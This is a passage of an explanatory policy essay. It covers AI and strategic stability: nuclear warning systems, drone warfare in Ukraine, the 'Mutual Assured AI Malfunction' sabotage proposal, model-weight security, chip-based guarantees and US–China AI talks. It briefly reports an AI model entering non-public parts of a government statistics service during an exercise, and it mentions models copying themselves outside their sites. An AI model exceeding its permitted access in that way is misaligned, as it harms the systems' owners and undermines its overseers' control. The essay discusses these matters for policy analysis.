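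Command systems and weapons are slow to change. Generous and colleagues note that the first of the new American missile submarines, begun in 2020, is due in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensors tenfold from 2030. By 2040, navies would face a century's worth of progress, before the last of those submarines had made its first patrol. This is a thought experiment, and tests at sea would be hard to speed up so much, but cryptography has now shown that a sudden discovery is possible where computers can do all the work.

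Generous and colleagues doubt that engineers could protect existing systems against every weakness that AI might find. They would rather prepare many different ways of striking back, though they admit that this could start a destabilising arms race. Extra radio links and spare command posts are safer than new kinds of weapon by Ellsberg's standard, because they add less to a state's ability to strike first.

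A rival can see a spare command post or aircraft but cannot inspect the software inside, so governments have tried to reassure each other with promises. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise rules out a machine that launches on its own and does not reduce either side's ability to retaliate, but neither side can verify that the other is keeping it.

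Human control also achieves less if AI decides what the human sees. There have been no nuclear missile attacks to train a warning program on, so engineers must use simulated ones. An enemy may also find inputs that fool the program. If officers rejected nine out of ten false alarms when they checked the radar and satellite data themselves, but only half when they read a summary by the program that raised the alarm, five times as many false alarms would reach the president.

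In March 2003 an older automated system, an American Patriot air-defence battery near the Iraqi border, classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had less than a minute to decide, trusted the display and fired, killing both airmen. AI is safer in tasks where someone can catch a mistake before it does harm, such as checking new software before engineers install it.

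### Drones and air defence in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested automated defence on a much larger scale than any nuclear command system has. By 2025 small drones watched the front almost continuously, and vehicles within about 15 km of it were in constant danger. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute estimated early that year that these drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. In June 2025 Seth Jones and Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) calculated that Russian troops near Kharkiv had been advancing about 50 metres a day, more slowly than the Allies on the Somme in 1916.

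This looks like the defence that Horst Afheldt wanted for West Germany, with drone pilots in place of infantry carrying anti-tank missiles. But drones were only one cause of the stalemate. Minefields did much to stop Ukraine's 2023 offensive, before drones were so numerous, and neither air force could fly freely over the front. Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, argued in 2023 that results in Ukraine had depended more on how well troops dug in, dispersed and kept reserves than on new equipment.

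Drones have also helped attackers. Ukraine used them, and jammed Russian drones, when it crossed into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and took about 1,000 square kilometres within about a week. Russia then used drones guided through optical fibre, which jamming cannot stop, to cut the Ukrainian supply road, and it recovered most of the area the following March. Drones can find an army moving across open ground more easily than one under cover, which favours the defender. The defender loses much of that advantage once the attacker can reach the roads behind the front.

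AI mainly helps a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut it off from its pilot. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that such software raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At 15 per cent, an army needs almost seven drones on average for each hit, and at 75 per cent it needs fewer than two. The gain is the same whether the target is an advancing tank or a gun defending a trench, so the software helps both defenders and attackers.

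Air defence favours the defender more clearly, at least against slow drones. Ukraine listens for them with a network of nearly 10,000 microphones, which cost roughly $500 each, and software works out their course from the sound. General James Hecker, who commanded US air forces in Europe, said in 2024 that gun crews alerted by the network had shot down 80 of 84 drones in one attack.

At first, Ukraine used some missiles that cost far more than their targets. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, and a Russian long-range drone perhaps $35,000. By 2025, Ukrainian companies were making small interceptor drones for about $3,000. If it takes two of them to stop one Russian drone, Russia's drone costs almost six times as much as the interceptors. The interceptor drones therefore pass Nitze's cost test, unlike Golden Dome's space interceptors.

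Russia responded by launching more drones at once. On the night of 6–7 September 2025 it launched about 800 drones and decoys. Ukraine's air force said it had stopped about 750, but more than 50 got through. Cheap interceptors are also much too slow to stop ballistic missiles. In October, the Financial Times reported that Ukraine's interception rate for those missiles had fallen from 37 per cent in August to 6 per cent in September, apparently because Russia had changed how they manoeuvre in the last part of their flight.

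A defence that lets one drone in 16 through would protect a city's power stations poorly, but it could save most of the bombers on an airfield. Interceptor drones around Russia's bases might have prevented much of the damage Ukraine did to Russian bombers in June 2025. They would have protected part of Russia's ability to retaliate without threatening any other country's nuclear forces, because their range is only a few tens of kilometres. But the same interceptors could travel with an invading army and protect it from the defender's drones, as Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles protected its troops in 1973.

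In 2024, Poland and the Baltic states began building bunkers, anti-tank ditches and sensor networks along their borders with Russia and Belarus, and they plan to support these defences with drones. Russian officers can see from satellite photographs that the ditches and bunkers are no use for an invasion. They will find it harder to judge the purpose of attack drones, which fit into ordinary lorries and which Ukraine has already used to support an advance into Russia.

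## Attack and reassurance in the race for advanced AI, 2023–2026

An outsider can learn even less about a country's intentions from its data centres than from its drones, because the same chips can answer customers' questions, help design medicines or train a military system. By 2023 several American companies were openly trying to build AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work. Some writers argued that the first country to have it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others and to keep doing so. A government that believed this might attack a rival's AI programme before it succeeded.

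### The motive for an attack

Such an attack would be preventive rather than pre-emptive. Governments have considered preventive attacks more often than they have carried them out. In the early 1960s American officials discussed crippling China's nuclear programme, but China tested its first bomb in October 1964 without interference.

Nuclear weapons that can survive an attack remove much of the motive to strike a rival over its AI. A state that can still destroy its rival's cities is very hard to conquer, however good the rival's AI. The fear of AI dominance is therefore largely a fear that AI will let a rival prevent nuclear retaliation. AI looks unlikely to make that possible by the mid-2030s, but Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a government might attack because it believes in the danger, whether or not it is real. A government might also mistake a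 company's project for a state's. After Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power.

Specialists disagree widely about how likely an attack is. Zachary Burdette and three colleagues at RAND argued in 2025 that AI probably would not cause a major war. In the preventive-war experiment in Nanjing, students often fought to avoid losing power, but they risked only tokens.

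A rival may also fear that the leading country will lose control of its own AI. Promises of good behaviour do not ease this fear, because it does not depend on the leading country's intentions.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of attack to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time. They argued that any state seeking a monopoly on superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) must expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described relations between the leading AI powers.

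Their proposal includes a ladder of possible attacks:

1. Spies read a project's messages and learn what to target.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training data, damage the model or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre or its power supply.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, and the conflict widens.

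The second step is modeled on Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Hendrycks and colleagues thought physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

Deterrence of this kind requires data centres to stay vulnerable. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Engineers would struggle to cool it and could hardly enlarge it if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise it, and a rival would have years to sabotage its construction.

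Hendrycks and colleagues wanted states to go further and agree not to fortify data centres, as the ABM Treaty had limited missile defences. They worried that even a rumour of fortification could cause alarm. They also recommended building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers had done with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. But this also makes an attack more tempting, since an attacker that expects to kill few people may also expect milder retaliation.

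Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. AI inspectors might do this without stealing secrets, by examining a project's code on site and reporting only whether it complied with the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped the standoff would give states time, and a reason, to develop ways of checking on each other, and did not want it to last for decades.

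### Silos and data centres

This proposal uses the reasoning of Cold War strategists, who wanted missiles to be protected, to argue that data centres should stay vulnerable. A missile silo protects a weapon that its owner needs for retaliation, so a rival that does not plan to attack loses little when the silo is hardened. A data centre has no such retaliatory role. If it is training a system that could dominate other countries, hardening it protects what its rivals fear, which makes it closer to the city defences of the 1960s than to a hardened silo.

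Hardening can also make an attack more likely while the work is under way. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival wants to use AI for conquest. The government would lose 200 if it were conquered, and 20 in retaliation and lost trade if it attacked the rival's data centre. An attack has a 90 per cent chance of success if the data centre is exposed and a 30 per cent chance if it is hardened. If the government waits a year, it will learn what its rival intends and can still attack if it has to.

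The expected loss from attacking now is 20 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 200 = 24. If the data centre will still be exposed next year, the expected loss from waiting is only 0.2 × (20 + 0.1 × 200) = 8, because the government will probably find it has no need to attack. If the data centre will be hardened by then, the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × (20 + 0.7 × 200) = 32.

| Situation | Average cost of attacking now | Average cost of waiting a year |
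|---|---|---|
| The data centre stays exposed | 24 | 8 |
| It will be hardened within the year | 24 | 32 |
| It will be hardened, and an attack costs 100 instead of 20 | 104 | 40 |

In the second row the government attacks at once, although it is no more suspicious than in the first. In the third row the data centre's owner can retaliate severely, as a nuclear power can, and the government waits. Nuclear missiles in silos and submarines may therefore protect a data centre from bombing better than reinforcing it with concrete would. They protect it less against secret sabotage, since few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a failed training run.

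In Iran, hardening a nuclear site created real pressure to attack before the work was finished. In 2012 Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", in which so much of its uranium enrichment would be inside a mountain at Fordow that Israeli bombs could no longer stop it. Other considerations outweighed this pressure for 13 years. Israel did not attack Iran's nuclear sites until June 2025, and American aircraft then dropped twelve of the largest conventional bombs in existence on Fordow.

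The comparison with missiles also fails because AI models are easy to copy. Destroying a silo destroys the missile in it, but a trained model is a file, and even a very large one of 4 terabytes can be copied in less than an hour at 10 gigabits a second. Once copies exist elsewhere, bombing one data centre achieves little unless the attacker can also destroy most of the other computers able to run the model. The attacker therefore has a second deadline, the end of training, even if nobody hardens anything.

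### Protection against theft

Leaving AI projects unprotected would also be dangerous because it would make theft easier. Whoever steals a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model and remove its safeguards. If a thief publishes the weights, nobody can take them back. Hendrycks and colleagues feared publication more than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely to use a model to make a biological weapon. Protection against theft therefore slows the spread of dangerous AI, which is in every government's interest.

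They recommended security good enough to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who want to release a model on principle, but not the best state spies. Stopping those spies could take years of extreme effort, would make sabotage more likely, and might require American companies to remove their Chinese researchers, who make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most of these companies. A 2024 RAND study by Sella Nevo and colleagues had similarly set out five levels of security for model weights and concluded that the highest, against the most capable states, was not yet achievable.

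Companies will find it hard to keep terrorists out while leaving an opening for spies. As models like Claude Mythos Preview spread, small groups will gain hacking abilities that only intelligence agencies used to have. Defences strong enough to stop these groups will also stop many of the agencies.

Some protection should actually reassure a rival, especially one that worries about the leading country losing control of its AI. In the 1990s the United States paid to secure Russian nuclear material because it did not want anyone to steal it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest encouraging China to guard its AI chips for the same reason. How alarming a measure is depends mostly on which threat it addresses:

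| Measure | Main threat | Likely effect on a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting staff and limiting access to weights | Theft by insiders, criminals or terrorists | Mostly reassuring |
| Limiting a model's connections to the outside | A model that copies itself elsewhere | Reassuring |
| Spreading chips and power over several sites | Breakdowns and sabotage | Mixed |
| Deep burial or missile defence | Military attack | Alarming |

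### Detection, thresholds and escalation

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised the sabotage proposal within days of its publication in March 2025. They thought the comparison with mutual assured destruction was misleading because nuclear deterrence threatens a state for using its weapons, whereas the proposal threatens a state for developing a technology. They also doubted that governments could agree on which projects were dangerous enough to attack, or could keep such attacks from escalating.

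Satellites can photograph a new data centre and its power lines, but they cannot detect a better training method that achieves the same result with a tenth of the chips. Jason Ross Arnold, an American political scientist, argued in 2025 that governments would therefore miss some real breakthroughs and attack some harmless projects. Spies inside AI companies could provide some of the missing information, but their governments would have to believe them.

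There is also no obvious moment at which to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues most feared an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and produce ever better successors. But AI systems already help to develop their successors and are likely to take over the work gradually. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, argued that the last stage might be too fast for anyone to respond. Rivals would then have to act earlier, against much weaker systems, which companies also want for ordinary business. Nuclear deterrence worked with vague thresholds too, as supporters can reply, but a government could at least tell whether a nuclear weapon had exploded.

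Secrecy is a further problem for the proposal, because a threat deters only if the other side knows about it, while covert sabotage works best if nobody notices. Hendrycks and colleagues see the unpredictability of training as useful cover for an attack, but it also means that an innocent failure can look like sabotage. If one large training run in five failed for ordinary reasons and a rival sabotaged one in a hundred, only about one failure in 21 would be sabotage. In a crisis, officials who were already suspicious might blame the rival for all of them.

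Sabotage often causes only a delay. Stuxnet probably disabled about 1,000 centrifuges, and Iran replaced them within months. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found from Iraqi sources that Iraq began a larger and better-hidden nuclear weapons programme after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor. An attack also gives a country more reason to harden and conceal whatever it builds next.

The means of sabotage are easy to lose, because a hacker's way into a data centre disappears when the owner repairs the flaw. AI now finds flaws in large numbers, so this could happen overnight. An intelligence agency that relies on such access may feel that it has to use it before it is gone, much like a general with missiles on open launch pads. Mutual assured destruction became more stable when both sides had weapons, such as submarine-launched missiles, that could survive a first strike and did not have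 to be used quickly. States will certainly spy on each other's AI projects, and probably interfere with some of them, but this kind of deterrence has no equivalent of the submarine to make it stable.

### What a promise has to cost

A country can also try to convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to destroy or subjugate them. Patell and Guest call this "restraint" and use a simple game to examine when rivals would believe it. State A is on course to gain a decisive advantage. It is either restrained or aggressive, and state B cannot tell which. B can start a preventive war, in which each side loses c, or let A continue. If A then exploits its advantage, B loses V_B, which is more than c. An aggressive A gains V_D from exploiting its advantage, while a restrained A gains nothing.

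A government cannot show that it is restrained by spending money it cannot get back, though governments often use such spending to signal what they want. Suppose war costs each side 20 and dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive A. A restrained A would spend up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would spend up to 120, because avoiding the war saves it 20 and leaves it free to take the 100. An aggressive A would therefore match any payment a restrained A would make, so B learns nothing from the payment.

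A promise can work better if breaking it carries a heavy penalty. Political scientists call making such a promise "tying hands". In the basic game, both kinds of state keep the promise if and only if the penalty is at least V_D, the gain from dominance, which is 100 in the example. If the penalty is only 30, an aggressive A promises restraint, waits until it is strong enough, and then breaks its word for a net gain of 70. If the penalty is large enough to bind both kinds of state, B does not need to know which kind it faces.

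It is hard to think of a penalty that large. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States profited from it. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but they would have little power over a country that no longer needed them.

Leaders also change. If there is a chance p that a restrained state turns aggressive before it gains its advantage, B starts a war when p × V_B is greater than c, or

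p > c/V_B.

This has the same form as Ellsberg's threshold for a first strike, except that B fears what a different government in A might do in a few years, not an immediate attack. If B would lose 20 from war and 200 from subjugation, the threshold is 10 per cent. A country that elects a president every four years may find it hard to convince a rival that the chance of subjugation is lower than that. If A's hardened nuclear forces let it retaliate so severely that B would lose 100 from war, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, and A's promises matter less.

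In reality a rival would be unsure about several things at once: whether AI can produce a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get there first, and whether an American government would use it for conquest. If it puts these chances at 50, 50 and 60 per cent, the overall danger is 15 per cent, above the threshold of 10. Reassurance that lowers the last figure to 30 per cent brings the total down to 7.5. This is the best argument for modest measures, even though none of them would stop a determined aggressor.

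Patell and Guest suggest several steps the United States could take to reassure other countries. American companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could require presidents to consult it before a first strike and could narrow the exceptions that let them conceal covert operations. The Pentagon could tell more members of Congress about secret weapons developed with AI. Some of these steps might do harm, since a new rule about AI weapons could convince foreign officials that such weapons were close.

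A much bolder idea is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. This is the opposite of hardening, because the United States would deliberately leave its chips exposed. To attack without losing them, it would have to seize them at the same moment, which is harder than attacking the victim alone. But the chips would have to be worth as much to the United States as dominance, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that Washington would agree to anything like this today.

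### Active shields

Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for his work on molecular machines, had proposed a more technical form of reassurance in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). Most defensive weapons are also useful for attack, but Drexler thought that better sensors and computers could overcome this problem. An "active shield" would monitor its surroundings and act only against an attack. One kind would work like an immune system, using tiny machines to destroy other tiny machines.

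Drexler returned to the subject in essays published online in 2025. He argued that AI, by doing much of the designing and building, could let countries produce defensive systems quickly and in very large numbers, and could help them check on each other without exposing every secret. Rivals that understood this might prefer defensive stability, with both sides hard to attack, to a race that either could lose. This is close to the safest of Jervis's four worlds, where defence has the advantage and everyone can recognise it. Both sides would need to make the transition together, as Nitze said of missile defences. But the AI-driven factories that Drexler expects could make offensive weapons just as quickly.

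Patell and Guest set three conditions for active shields to reassure anyone:

1. Rivals must be confident that the weapons really are active shields, that nobody can remove the restrictions, and that the owner is not building unrestricted replacements.
2. The shields must make up a large enough part of the owner's arsenal, or it can simply attack with everything else.
3. Neither the owner nor an enemy must be able to deceive the shield about whether an attack is taking place.

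A nuclear power that wants to keep its deterrent would fail the second condition. Suppose the United States had interceptors that could fire only at incoming missiles. If it struck Russia first with its other missiles and Russia fired back with its last 100, the interceptors would detect an attack and stop as many as they could. A rule against firing first therefore does not remove McNamara's objection to defending cities. The interceptors would also need to switch off if their owner had started the war. Patell and Guest describe locks of that kind, which would disable important military equipment after a first strike, but an enemy would then have a reason to fake evidence of one.

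The third condition requires a machine to judge whether an attack is under way, which the radar at Thule got wrong in 1960 and the Soviet satellites got wrong in 1983. The machine would also have to resist people trying to mislead it, including some on its own side, and current AI systems are easy to deceive with specially prepared inputs. Full certainty may not be necessary, however, because a rival would have less to fear from a shield that usually worked in defence and usually failed when its owner struck first.

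Simpler restrictions look more practical. In a system called geofencing, a weapon checks its own position and disables itself outside a permitted area. Determining where a weapon is is much easier than determining who started a war. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III missile that would stop working in an adversary's airspace. But such a missile could not retaliate against that adversary either, so geofencing suits weapons meant for use near home. If attack drones in Poland and the Baltic states could not fly more than a few kilometres past the border, Russian officers could more easily believe that the drones were for defence. Polish officers might object that they need to hit supply roads beyond that limit.

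American nuclear weapons already have electronic locks that stop anyone from using them without the right code. The locks protect against a rogue officer, but a foreign government wants protection against the president, who controls the codes.

### Guarantees built into chips

Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Some researchers therefore want to build guarantees into the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues describe features that companies could mostly add to chips already in use through software updates. A chip could measure how long signals take to travel between it and known locations. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that responds within two milliseconds is at most 300 km away. Chips could also require a regularly renewed licence, or connect only to other approved chips, which would make a secret data centre harder to assemble.

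These features are mainly meant to prevent smuggling. Onni Aarne, James Petrie and others have proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which would also control how chips are used. A secure processor beside each AI chip would check that the chip's work followed agreed rules, and a protective casing would disable the chip if anyone opened it. Two governments might agree, for example, that no AI trained on such chips could help to track missile submarines or break into nuclear command systems. Each could then develop AI for medicine and business while assuring the other that its deterrent was safe. This would protect each side's ability to retaliate more directly than any agreement about data centres.

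The processor can enforce a rule only if someone can define it. A model good at general research can improve sonar even if its developers never trained it on submarines, and engineers may then use the results without any AI. Models also help to develop their successors, so each would have to pass the restriction on to the next. Patell and Guest add that a restriction nobody can remove might lock in a mistake, and they cite an estimate that the technology is several years away.

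Chips without the guarantee would remain in use for some time. If the world's computing power doubled every year, chips made before a given date would provide an eighth of it three years later. The concern would then be a hidden stock of chips, or a factory making them outside the agreement, because other governments can check the chips they know about but cannot easily prove there are no others.

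China would also have to trust the hardware. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned the American chip company Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any hidden means of remote control. A guarantee processor would be a hidden means of control unless both sides could inspect its design and test factory samples, so American and Chinese engineers would probably have to develop it together.

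### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during the eighth round of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to the Chinese list of results in People's Daily Online's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

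The American version is similar but replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Some commentators compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but the White House did not explain what kind of incident would justify using it.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during a training and evaluation exercise. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect an attack. A prompt message from Washington through such a channel, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, might prevent a dangerous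 response.

A channel works better if both sides know when to use it. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they signed an agreement listing events that required an immediate warning, including an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, unidentified objects on a missile-warning system and interference with that system. The United States and China have published no such list for AI, and have not said who will staff the channel or what should follow an alert. Christopher LaRoche, in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that EconoTimes summarises, argued that without shared criteria either government might still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, argue that the two governments should get used to such exchanges before they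 need them.

The channel is most useful for accidents, which both sides want to explain. It helps less with sabotage, since a government that had secretly damaged a training run would deny it, and its denial would sound the same as an honest one. Inspections or guarantees built into chips could provide better evidence, but neither government has announced any.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America reported that month that the agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks. The agreement goes further than Biden and Xi's 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is just as hard to verify.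 It concerns how armies use AI rather than how far ahead one country may get. The September list contains no limit on the training of large AI systems and no promise to leave the other side's data centres alone.
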